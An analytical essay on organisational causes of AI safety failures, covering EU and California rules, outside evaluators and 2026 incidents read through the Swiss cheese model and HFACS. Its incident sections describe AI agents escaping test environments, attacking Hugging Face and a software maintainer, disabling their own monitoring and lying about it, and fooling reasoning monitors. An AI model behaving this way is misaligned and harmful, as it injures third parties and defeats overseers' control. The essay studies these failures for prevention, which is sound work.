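The European rules come closest to Reason's concerns. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI; 2025) commits companies that sign it to assigning responsibility for the most serious risks at every level, from the board to the operational teams. They can meet part of this commitment by giving the job of monitoring risk to a senior executive who does not also run research or products. Their management bodies must check whether the people responsible for risk have appropriate staff, money, information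 and computing power.

Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples of what this looks like include:

- staff can challenge decisions about serious risks;
- incentives discourage excessive risk-taking;
- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns;
- the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about such risks.

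These measures address the conditions that weaken layers of defence. Adequate resources can improve testing, monitoring and security together, and a risk executive with no product to ship has less reason to rush them. But the separation is only partial, because that executive and the head of products presumably report to the same chief executive. The culture measures are also loosely worded. The staff survey is only an example, so a company could sign the code without ever running one.

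The code's rules on incidents are stricter about timing than about causes. A company has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The root cause analysis that follows should cover the model's outputs, the inputs and any failures of safeguards, but there is no mention of deadlines, staffing or management decisions. The company must also describe the chain of events, which could include these. Still, it could probably satisfy the wording by describing the failures without explaining what led to them.

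The European Commission notes that the safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Even these providers can show that they comply with the underlying law in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, so it is too early to judge their effect.

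California's law, SB 53, relies more on whistleblowers. Developers may not stop covered employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. They must also provide a reasonable channel for anonymous internal reports, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains. Whoever files a report gets monthly updates, and officers and directors see the reports and the company's responses at least quarterly, unless the report accuses them. Covered employees who suffer retaliation can sue, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

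This channel also changes a condition, because it lets a warning about any layer get past a manager who would rather ignore it. It should help with structural secrecy but does much less about production pressure, since the directors who read the warning may want the release as much as the manager did.

The law may also leave out employees who are well placed to find latent conditions. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy complains that the final text covers only certain staff and only certain catastrophic threats. Someone in finance, for example, may be the first to see that the testing budget has shrunk, but may not be covered.

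SB 53 also requires incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must submit quarterly summaries of their risk assessments, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. An incident report works more like another layer of defence, since it comes after one failure and may prevent the next. The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law, which may make companies more candid but also makes it harder for others to learn from them. Barkett and colleagues recommend a system closer to aviation's, in which individuals report problems anonymously and nobody tries to assign blame.

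Federal incident reporting was at an earlier stage. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a new US body, the Super Intelligence Force, ordered work on reporting mechanisms at its first meeting in October.

### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluation adds a layer of defence, but its value depends heavily on how independent the evaluator is from the company. In the two-state example, an extra layer unaffected by the company's troubles was five times as useful as one that shared them. Even an outside evaluator can be affected by those troubles, for example if it depends on the company for money, access to the model or enough time for testing.

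Outside testers are not yet very independent. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their external testers. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires independent audits. OpenAI and Anthropic have also called for outside checks while developing private oversight systems, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026). If companies choose and pay their own examiners, they could repeat Boeing's arrangement with the FAA. Barkett and colleagues prefer evaluators who have other sources of funding, can examine a model without the developer's cooperation and are free to publish what they find.

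The US government has already acted as an evaluator. *AISN #77*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, reports that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners, at the government's request, to allow time for capability assessments, and launched it publicly on 9 July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). This added a check between the developer and the public. But the White House has decided not to publish its framework for evaluating such models, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), so outsiders can't tell how much the government's check has in common with the company's own tests.

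A law that required government approval before every release would make this layer permanent. If officials relied on the company's test results, any weaknesses in those results would affect their decisions too. But approval could change the conditions around the other layers. The developer would have to show that a model was safe enough, which would reverse the burden of proof that Barkett and colleagues worry about. Rivals subject to the same law would also have to wait for approval.

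Government evaluators who worked inside the companies could learn more, because they could see how much time testers had and whose objections managers had overruled. They would need the right to inspect schedules and budgets as well as models, or they would mostly be repeating tests. They might also grow close to the people they were checking, as the FAA did with Boeing, so rotating them would probably help.

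### Do rules about culture become paperwork?

Banking provides the strongest evidence for critics of culture rules. According to the Financial Stability Board, an international body, financial supervisors have been looking for formal ways to assess risk culture since at least 2012, when a progress report recommended it. Yet when Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory issues, most of them about governance and controls. Starling Insights, a publication on culture in finance, reports that the bank had responded to supervisors' findings with box-ticking. In a separate Starling Insights report, people who discussed the supervision of culture said that efforts to have leaders set the right tone had had limited success, and that firms tended to make superficial fixes.

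The panel behind the AI Safety Index has the same worry about AI laws. Barkett and colleagues add a deeper reason for it: organisations usually drift while following their procedures, so another procedure may change nothing. A company could appoint a risk executive, publish a whistleblowing policy and hold an annual briefing, and still overrule every objection that threatened a launch date.

Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* cites research finding that firms improve their internal reporting policies when regulators take whistleblowing seriously. This is encouraging, but the research concerns policies, and Meta's record shows that conduct can depart far from policy.

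A company's written statements about safety might change nothing on their own, but they become useful when someone can safely contradict them. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. The Institute for Law & AI points out that employees who report a breach of these duties have legal protection. Suppose a company states that its testers get four weeks with each new model, and they actually get four days. A tester covered by the law could cite the statement as evidence, with some legal protection for doing so. Without the statement, the tester could only complain about being rushed.

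Silicon Valley Bank also doesn't fit the objection perfectly, because its supervisors had found many of the bank's weaknesses but delayed downgrading it even as their concerns grew. An AI regulator that learnt of rushed tests or ignored warnings would need the power to delay a release, and the willingness to use it before anything went wrong.

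## Do recent incidents and experiments show organisational causes?

Two incidents in July 2026 had organisational causes, which the organisations have largely described themselves. At OpenAI, some staff saw early signs of trouble, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand them. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, staff kept a risky test setting that they had judged acceptable for weaker models. Neither organisation blames a deadline or a rival.

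### Four levels of causes

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) turns Reason's model into a checklist for investigators. Scott Shappell of the Civil Aviation Medical Institute and Doug Wiegmann of the University of Illinois developed it for military aviation, where some form of human error was a primary cause of 80% of flight accidents in the US Navy and Marine Corps. It sorts causes into 19 categories at four levels:

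1. unsafe acts, such as a pilot's misjudged landing;
2. preconditions for unsafe acts, such as the pilot's fatigue;
3. unsafe supervision, such as a flight schedule that left no time for rest, or a known problem that a supervisor failed to correct;
4. organisational influences, such as a budget that left the squadron short of pilots.

The first level roughly matches Reason's active failures, and latent conditions belong mostly to the other three. The scheme is useful because investigators who use it have to consider every level. If a level is empty at the end, either there was no cause at that level or nobody looked for one.

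HFACS has no obvious place for an AI agent, meaning a model that works through a long task by itself using software tools. The coding below covers only what people did or failed to do. OpenAI and AISI were running their tests to find out how dangerous the models could be, so the agents were closer to the hazard than to the crew. An investigator could instead treat the agent like a pilot, with its attack as the unsafe act and its training as a precondition, but that would make it tempting to end the investigation at the agent.

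### What OpenAI's staff knew before the break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. AI agents got out of the isolated test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to their tasks. OpenAI's technical report on the incident is mostly about security and model behaviour, but its chronology includes several decisions by people:

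- Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using a shared internal service as a message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the message board again. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the shared service had gone down, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline and blocked the routes it had identified.
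- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an attack. OpenAI found evidence linking its own agents to the attack only on 20 July, so the victim discovered the break-in first.

Some people at OpenAI had therefore seen the agents' messages more than six weeks before the break-in. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the communication on it. Barkett and colleagues cite this incident when discussing false assurance from past success, but it seems to be better evidence for another of their mechanisms, structural secrecy.

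The restart on 7 July is the most revealing decision. OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, and the agents then found another. In the Swiss cheese model, this is much like plugging a hole in a slice without addressing whatever makes the holes. The test itself partly drove the agents' behaviour. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI discovered this during its investigation. Somebody could have checked earlier whether the tasks were solvable, but it is an inference that the omission was an organisational failure rather than one team's oversight.

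OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the test could continue, or who approved the restart. The timing of the restart is weak evidence of production pressure. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly two days later, on 9 July, and a version of that model took part in the break-in. But the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and a company with no launch that week might have restarted just as quickly.

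The report's two chapters of lessons cover security and alignment. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents, and concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its action plan nevertheless includes organisational changes. OpenAI will specify which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part in the response, and who may pause a test or approve restarting it. Specifying who may pause or restart a test would fill the kind of gap that Carlucci and colleagues found in the rules for narrowing a model's use.

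Under a new rule, OpenAI expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. With this rule in place, the responders on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert, which would help when on-call staff are overloaded.

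### A setting that AISI did not revisit in time

AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed its own. AISI was testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, over 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

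AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, because it wanted to know what the models could do in conditions like those of a real attacker. AISI says it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier generations of models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". That is a latent condition of the kind Wreathall had in mind when he suggested the word. The original decision may have been sensible, but it became a weakness as the models grew more capable.

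AISI also names other causes. Its security team noticed the activity through general monitoring, because there was no system designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, staff had misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI says this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet for attacks or deception, since this had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well.

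The table shows both incidents coded with HFACS. "Stated" means the organisation itself reports the fact, but assigning that fact to an HFACS level is still a judgement.

| Level | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop (stated) | Staff misconfigured some of the instructions (stated) |
| Preconditions | Leaders did not know what other staff had seen (partly inferred) | Staff had no live monitor built for the test (stated) |
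| Supervision | OpenAI restarted the tests before it understood the agents' communication (inferred) | Nobody reviewed internet access soon enough (stated) |
| Organisational influences | Monitoring of models' reasoning concentrated on coding, not research (stated); authority to stop a test was unclear (inferred) | Internet access was the default for cybersecurity tests (stated) |

Both organisations' reports only partly cover the top level of HFACS, which includes money, staffing and the pace of work. Neither report discusses whether the teams had enough people or were in a hurry. An understaffed team might well postpone a review of its test settings, but so might a well-staffed team that had never had an incident. AISI sells no models, so any pressure on its team probably did not come from commercial competition.

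AISI's corrections include organisational changes. Staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which was previously the default. AISI also paused its most dangerous cybersecurity tests. On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing after about two months of work, which included changes to how it makes decisions about risk.

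### One purpose, several missing layers

In both incidents, the wish to measure everything a model can do is a good candidate for a single condition that weakened several safeguards at once.

OpenAI's tests ran without most of the protections that it gives its products. The models had no filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests, none of the usual instructions to stay within bounds, and no second model to review risky actions. OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning had also concentrated on coding inside the company, and much less on research. Afterwards OpenAI estimated what some of these layers would have done:

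- The product version of its instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.
- The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.
- The monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

These are OpenAI's own estimates, some of them preliminary, and it made them after it knew what to look for. They can't be multiplied together, because OpenAI tested the layers against much the same behaviour. But they suggest that one part of the company had useful safeguards that another part lacked.

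Testers have a good reason to switch off a filter when measuring a model's abilities, because they can't see what the model can do if the filter blocks it from trying. That reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only watches and alerts staff. OpenAI has now extended its monitoring to training and tests of its most advanced models, so it evidently doesn't think monitoring would spoil the results.

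AISI describes its own settings as standard in tests of advanced models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports three more incidents, in which Claude models running without cyber safeguards gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These models were never meant to have internet access, but a partner company had misconfigured its test environment. A configuration check would have caught that mistake, but AISI had opened its connection on purpose, so a check there would only have confirmed that the settings were as intended.

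Testers removed several layers of defence together to learn which ones the finished product would need. This looks like a common cause that crosses organisations. It differs from the causes that most writers on AI catastrophe emphasise because it came from a wish to make AI safer rather than from greed or haste.

The incidents can't show how often the practice leads to trouble. AISI identified no unauthorised action in 112 of the 122 runs in its test. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. At OpenAI, agents working on separate tasks also shared what they had found. Someone who treated each run as an independent trial would misjudge how much the results could vary.

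Some of the layers that held were outside the organisation running the test. A project maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in a secure environment. AISI's choice of settings affected neither of them. These cases don't justify relying on outsiders, because AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

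### Investigations that stop at the model

Two further reports on the AISI incident, both published on 23 October, look almost entirely at the model. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) treats alignment as one dimension of what happened and says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. The full study behind that post, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), leaves security and monitoring to other teams at AISI. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic (2026) examines the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded its limits, starting with the worst.

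Limiting an analysis to the model is reasonable when other people are investigating the organisation, as they were at AISI. The model studies also test one of the organisational explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues returned Mythos 5 to the moment before it submitted the malicious code, with all its actions simulated. They edited the summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample that included all 16 pieces. When they also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples.

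So the missing instruction that AISI listed among the causes probably mattered a lot. In this replay, a plain prohibition was far more effective than any amount of evidence about who might get hurt. But the model received the prohibition just as it was about to attack, and a general rule written weeks earlier might work less well. A 12% failure rate would also be far too high for the only barrier between an agent and the public.

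The same study found a common cause that is technical. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by reasoning, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file that any human programmer who uses AI tools might have. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. They cite a separate incident, which Anthropic analysed itself, in which one of the company's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour. If the reasoning misleads the monitor too, one mistake defeats both the model's training and the layer meant to catch failures of that training. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, reasoned very explicitly about their attempts to deceive automated graders, which should make monitoring easier.

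This weakness appears in more than one company's models, and better management alone would not remove it. Six of the seven models in the replay, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked separately, they said attacking would harm real people. Opus 5.5, the newest Anthropic model in the comparison, did not attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

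A manager still decides what to do about a known technical weakness. After this study, anyone who relies on a monitor that reads a model's reasoning has been warned that the monitor may accept bad excuses. If they don't also add a monitor that checks actions, the gap will be a latent condition at the supervision level.

### A late notice and a weakened monitor

Two other OpenAI incidents are harder to classify. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

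Because the delay came after the breach, it could have contributed only to later incidents, by leaving other organisations no chance to learn from this one before July. If OpenAI discovered the breach only in September, its monitoring was at fault. If it discovered the breach in June and waited, the fault lay in its decisions about disclosure. Better monitoring would solve only the first problem. Either way, the gap of at least two months was much longer than the 15 days that California allows for the incidents its law covers.

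The other disclosure came on 20 October. ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reports two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

That would be an explanation at the level of the model. An investigator using HFACS would also ask why an agent was able to change the system that was monitoring it. It is fairly safe to infer that the agents' permissions were too broad, but the reason is less clear. Perhaps the agents needed those permissions for their work, in which case OpenAI had given them both a task and some control over the safeguard on that task. The operators at Chernobyl were in a similar position when they switched off safety systems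 to finish their test. Limiting what agents can change would protect the monitor even if nobody found out why these two agents behaved as they did.

### Who gets to question the staff?

The organisations investigated themselves first, so we know mostly what they chose to publish about their decisions. Three days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. OpenAI later published its long technical report. It also brought in the security company CrowdStrike and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, but asked METR and Redwood to assess the models' behaviour.

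Anthropic has agreed to a broader investigation of the incidents in its partner's test environment. It says that METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks. Investigators who can interview staff can find out things that a transcript of an agent's actions doesn't contain, such as whether staff were short of time or whether someone had objected to the settings.

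### A safety lead for AI agents

Incidents can suggest organisational causes, but they can't show what would have happened in a better-organised team. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing this in *Aligning AI Teams*, by experimentally comparing teams of AI agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks. They found that teams can act less safely. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others might act. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored or deflected problems.

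Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. Group chats and having the agents criticise one another's work did not reliably help.

In the Swiss cheese model, mutual criticism is like adding slices, because it adds checks. A safety lead or a shared specification changes who is responsible for checking, which could affect how well every agent checks. The result favours Reason's view that the condition behind the layers matters, at least in these teams.

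It also raises a problem beyond shared causes. If checkers relax because they know about one another, each new layer weakens the rest. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that a single checker misses 10% of problems. Three equally careful and independent checkers would together miss only 0.1%. But if each of the three relaxes so much that it misses half of the problems, together they will miss 12.5%, more than the single checker misses. The three do better than the single checker only if each misses less than about 46%.

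The result applies only partly to human organisations. People also leave problems to one another, and the Hugging Face incident looks somewhat like this, since several groups at OpenAI each saw part of the problem and none of them stopped it. OpenAI's plan to name the teams responsible for such incidents is a similar remedy. But an AI agent acting as safety lead has no career to protect and no colleagues who will resent a delay, so the experiment can't show whether a human lead would withstand those pressures. The chief risk officer in Hendrycks and colleagues' story was also a named safety lead, but had no real influence.

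The findings apply more directly to companies where AI agents do much of the work, including work on the next models. Such a company can easily copy the remedy by making one agent in each team explicitly responsible for safety. The choice of model matters, because if this safety lead runs on the same model as the rest of the team, it may accept the same bad excuses that Mythos 5 made for its attack. A lead built on a different model would probably share fewer of those errors, though models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. People still have to decide what happens when the lead objects but the managers want the work finished.

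## Would a well-run laboratory be enough?

A well-run laboratory would probably not be enough. A laboratory with patient managers, frank staff and a cautious board could still cause a catastrophe if nobody knew how to make a very powerful AI system safe. But people in such a laboratory are more likely to notice that they lack a safe method, and to stop. So even someone pessimistic about the technical problem has a reason to care how managers run AI companies.

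### A careful process needs a workable idea

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone. A *Book Review* on the forum LessWrong explains that their claim applies under anything like present conditions and current techniques. They think the problem can be solved. In an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. On this view, people lack the necessary knowledge, and better management can't simply supply it.

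Their example of knowledge preventing a disaster is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up under the stands of a Chicago sports ground on 2 December 1942. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a supplement on the book's website, describes a reactor with no containment building, built from bricks stacked by high school dropouts who were waiting for the draft. Fermi predicted that this time the radioactivity would keep climbing, and had a control rod pulled out another twelve inches. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, reaching about 16,000 times its starting level before he shut the reactor down. The multiplication factor, which compares each generation of neutrons with the one before, was 1.0006. Fermi knew that a factor about 0.65% higher would have been disastrous. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that inspectors and an official handbook would have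 done little good if nobody had understood the bricks.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, describes a careful organisation that failed. NASA spent $813 million and many years on the Mars Observer probe, then lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky argues that a serious engineering process can only turn an idea that should work into one that does work. In his view, AI developers have no such idea, because they understand what happens inside their models far less well than NASA understood conditions in space.

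Two cases can't show how much organisation matters, and Fermi's success is as selectively chosen as Reason's disasters. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that Fermi could have been wrong. The Castle Bravo bomb test had three times its expected yield because the bomb's designers wrongly thought one form of lithium was inert.

People can also understand a danger and still fail to prevent it. A reader commented under the 2026 essay that at least two people had calculated, in classified reports, how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode as one later did. The remedy seemed too expensive for such a risk, so the manuals forbade operators to approach the conditions that could cause it. But to obey, operators needed a value that the control system didn't display and that a computer in another building had to calculate. If this account is right, the Soviet nuclear industry knew about the danger but failed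 to prevent it because of decisions about money and design.

Yudkowsky's own description of good engineers is a better reason to keep organisations in the analysis. He writes that their most basic skill is recognising which projects are far beyond them. An aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that reverses ageing would refuse. Whether a company listens to an engineer who refuses depends on its managers, its investors and its rivals.

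How much a better laboratory helps depends on the chance of finding a workable safety method in time. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 5%, and that there is a 20% chance that the laboratory is good enough to apply the method properly. The chance of a safe outcome is then 1%. Improving the laboratory until the second figure is 80% raises the chance of a safe outcome only to 4%. With a 90% chance of finding a method, the same improvement would raise the chance of a safe outcome from 18% to 72%.

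This calculation assumes that the laboratory goes ahead with or without a method. If a good laboratory without a method instead stops half the time, and everyone else stops whenever it does, the improvement raises the chance of safety from about 10% to 42%, even with only a 5% chance of a method. Getting everyone else to stop is very demanding, since rivals are free to continue when one laboratory stops. But that is a problem of competition and law, and better technical knowledge alone would not solve it either.

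Researchers also disagree about how much a developer can learn before the attempt that matters. Another comment under the essay collects replies from Paul Christiano, Sam Marks and Carlsmith, who expect useful lessons from experiments and from failures that people survive. Yudkowsky accepts that there will be lessons but doubts they will be enough, because a system that can't yet kill everyone differs in important ways from one that can. Another commenter points out that this is a disagreement about quantities, and the essay gives no way to settle it. If the lessons transfer, a laboratory that records and understands its near misses has a large advantage over one that restarts its tests without understanding what went wrong, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

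Other critics accept part of the book's argument but find it overconfident. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes one hopeful scenario in which developers first build AI agents as trustworthy as the best people alive, then direct them to solve the remaining problems. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) likewise treats the book's central premises as open.

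The organisation matters more if the technical problem turns out to be easy. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away behavioural problems that are easy to detect. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* replies that they could still fail unless companies and governments take the risk of extinction more seriously. Someone would have to look for the problems and delay a product to fix them.

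### Six requirements for an adequate project

Yudkowsky had earlier described a good laboratory in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, a document he wrote in November 2017 that grades projects on six requirements. The table gives the level he considered adequate for each.

| Requirement | What an adequate project has |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | A governing board whose members all understand how hard and dangerous alignment is |
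| Closure | Staff who all agree to keep dangerous research secret, even from colleagues who don't need it |
| Operational security | Protection good enough that a major government could not steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders who put avoiding harm to humanity ahead of their other good ideas |
| Alignment mindset | A technical lead who can invent new safety measures and has the authority to insist on them |
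| Resources | A lead of two years over everyone else |

Most of these requirements are organisational, and a board that doesn't understand the danger is a latent condition in Reason's sense. But one unmet requirement may be enough to ruin a project, whereas in the Swiss cheese model one working slice is enough to stop a hazard. If six independent layers each work 90% of the time, they all fail together once in a million cases. If a project needs six independent things and has a 90% chance of getting each, it gets all six only 53% of the time.

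Shared causes have the opposite effect here, because they make a project more likely to meet all its requirements together. With the same 90% figures, the chance of meeting all six could rise from 53% to as much as 90%. A board that understands the danger would probably choose a better technical lead and pay for better security, so its influence could extend beyond one of the six requirements.

Yudkowsky didn't think good organisation would guarantee success. In 2017 he guessed that if DeepMind met the requirements for command, closure, security and alignment mindset, "it might be possible to save the Earth". He compared the chance of success to an S-shaped curve with a long flat start, where a large improvement in one area achieves little while other areas are still very poor.

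Yudkowsky considered alignment mindset the hardest requirement, because people who lack it often can't recognise it in others. He also doubted that a brilliant programmer with only ordinary caution could succeed by following a written plan. Some of the plan's ideas would turn out to be wrong, and somebody would have to notice before a disaster. A company can't acquire this mindset by adopting a new procedure. Outsiders also find it hard to judge who has it, especially as Yudkowsky named only himself and Christiano as people who had come close.

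The document leaves a problem with secrecy unresolved. Telling outsiders very little makes a project's research harder to steal, but it also makes the project harder to inspect. Rushed tests or overruled objections could stay hidden unless the project admits inspectors whom it trusts with its secrets.

### A system that looks for the holes

Safeguards can also fail together when the hazard itself searches for a way through them. *AI safety mindset* explains that defenders in computer security face intelligent adversaries who will seek out any flaw. An AI system with harmful goals could do the same, and might be smarter than the people who designed its safeguards.

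This is different from a latent condition such as understaffing, which makes the holes larger whether or not anything is trying to get through them. A searching system can leave every hole as it was and find the place where they line up. Even if nobody in the organisation has done anything wrong, four layers are in good order, and their failures on ordinary cases are completely uncorrelated, a capable system might still find the one case that all of them miss.

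Tests may not reveal the danger, because a system that is waiting for a good time to do harm may behave well during them. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion, since a thief who wanted the billion would also repay the ten.

The two-state model, in which an organisation alternates between good and bad periods, shows how latent conditions and searching combine. In a good period, all four layers fail together about once in 105,000 attempts. A system that tried different approaches at random would need about 73,000 attempts for an even chance of getting through all four layers. In a bad period, when each layer fails half the time, it would need 11 attempts.

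A system that could recognise a bad period might also wait for one. The organisation spends a tenth of its time in bad periods, so an attempt at a random moment succeeds about 0.6% of the time. An attempt saved for a bad period succeeds about 6% of the time, although no layer has become any weaker. A staff shortage that seemed tolerable because it was temporary would be much more dangerous with such a system.

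People decide how much a system searching for a way past its safeguards can learn about them, how many attempts it gets, and what happens after a failed one. If staff stop the system at the first attempt they catch and don't restart it until they understand what happened, it may never get enough attempts to succeed. This would not stop a system that could work out a successful approach before its first attempt. To guard against such a system, an organisation would have to limit how much damage it could do, or decide not to run it.

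### Do complex systems have accidents however well people run them?

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents even if everyone tries hard to be safe. He was concerned with systems whose parts interact in complex ways that operators can't foresee or follow, and which are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure quickly causes others. He considered the Three Mile Island accident normal in this sense. The plant's management had faults, but he thought one should expect such faults everywhere and that they did not cause the accident.

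Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, apply the theory to AI. They explain that reorganising may not help, because centralising control makes a system simpler but couples it more tightly, decentralising does the reverse, and no organisation can do both fully. They also warn that instruments can add to the confusion, as two conflicting pressure gauges did at Three Mile Island. Similarly, a tool that wrongly explains an AI system's behaviour may be worse than one that only reports a fault.

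Research on high-reliability organisations started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident. Williams and Yampolskiy list traits that the organisational theorist Karl Weick found in these organisations, including a priority on safety, redundancy, constant training and a culture of vigilance. They also limit how much they learn by trial and error, and they deal with Perrow's dilemma by having everyone share the same goals and letting staff on the spot make decisions.

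The two theories predict different outcomes for AI developers. If Perrow is right, well-run and badly run companies with similar systems will have similar rates of the accidents he describes, and another monitor may cause some of these accidents by adding interactions. The remedy would be to make systems simpler or more loosely connected, or not to build some of them. If the high-reliability researchers are right, companies with those traits will have fewer accidents than others with equally complex systems, and a new monitor will help if staff practise using it.

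The same event can often support either theory. On 11 November 1982, NASA sent its Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to manage its ageing battery. Yudkowsky recounts that the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. An unexpected interaction had disabled the means of repair, much as Perrow would predict. A commenter on his essay replies that more diligence on Earth could have prevented the mistake, which is closer to the high-reliability view.

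An absence of accidents doesn't settle the matter either. If five AI companies each had a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year, all five would go ten years without one about 61% of the time. At 0.1%, they would do so about 95% of the time. Such a record would therefore favour the lower figure by only about 1.6 to 1, although the two risks differ by a factor of ten. The high-reliability studies have a further weakness, because researchers chose the organisations for their good records, and some may have been lucky.

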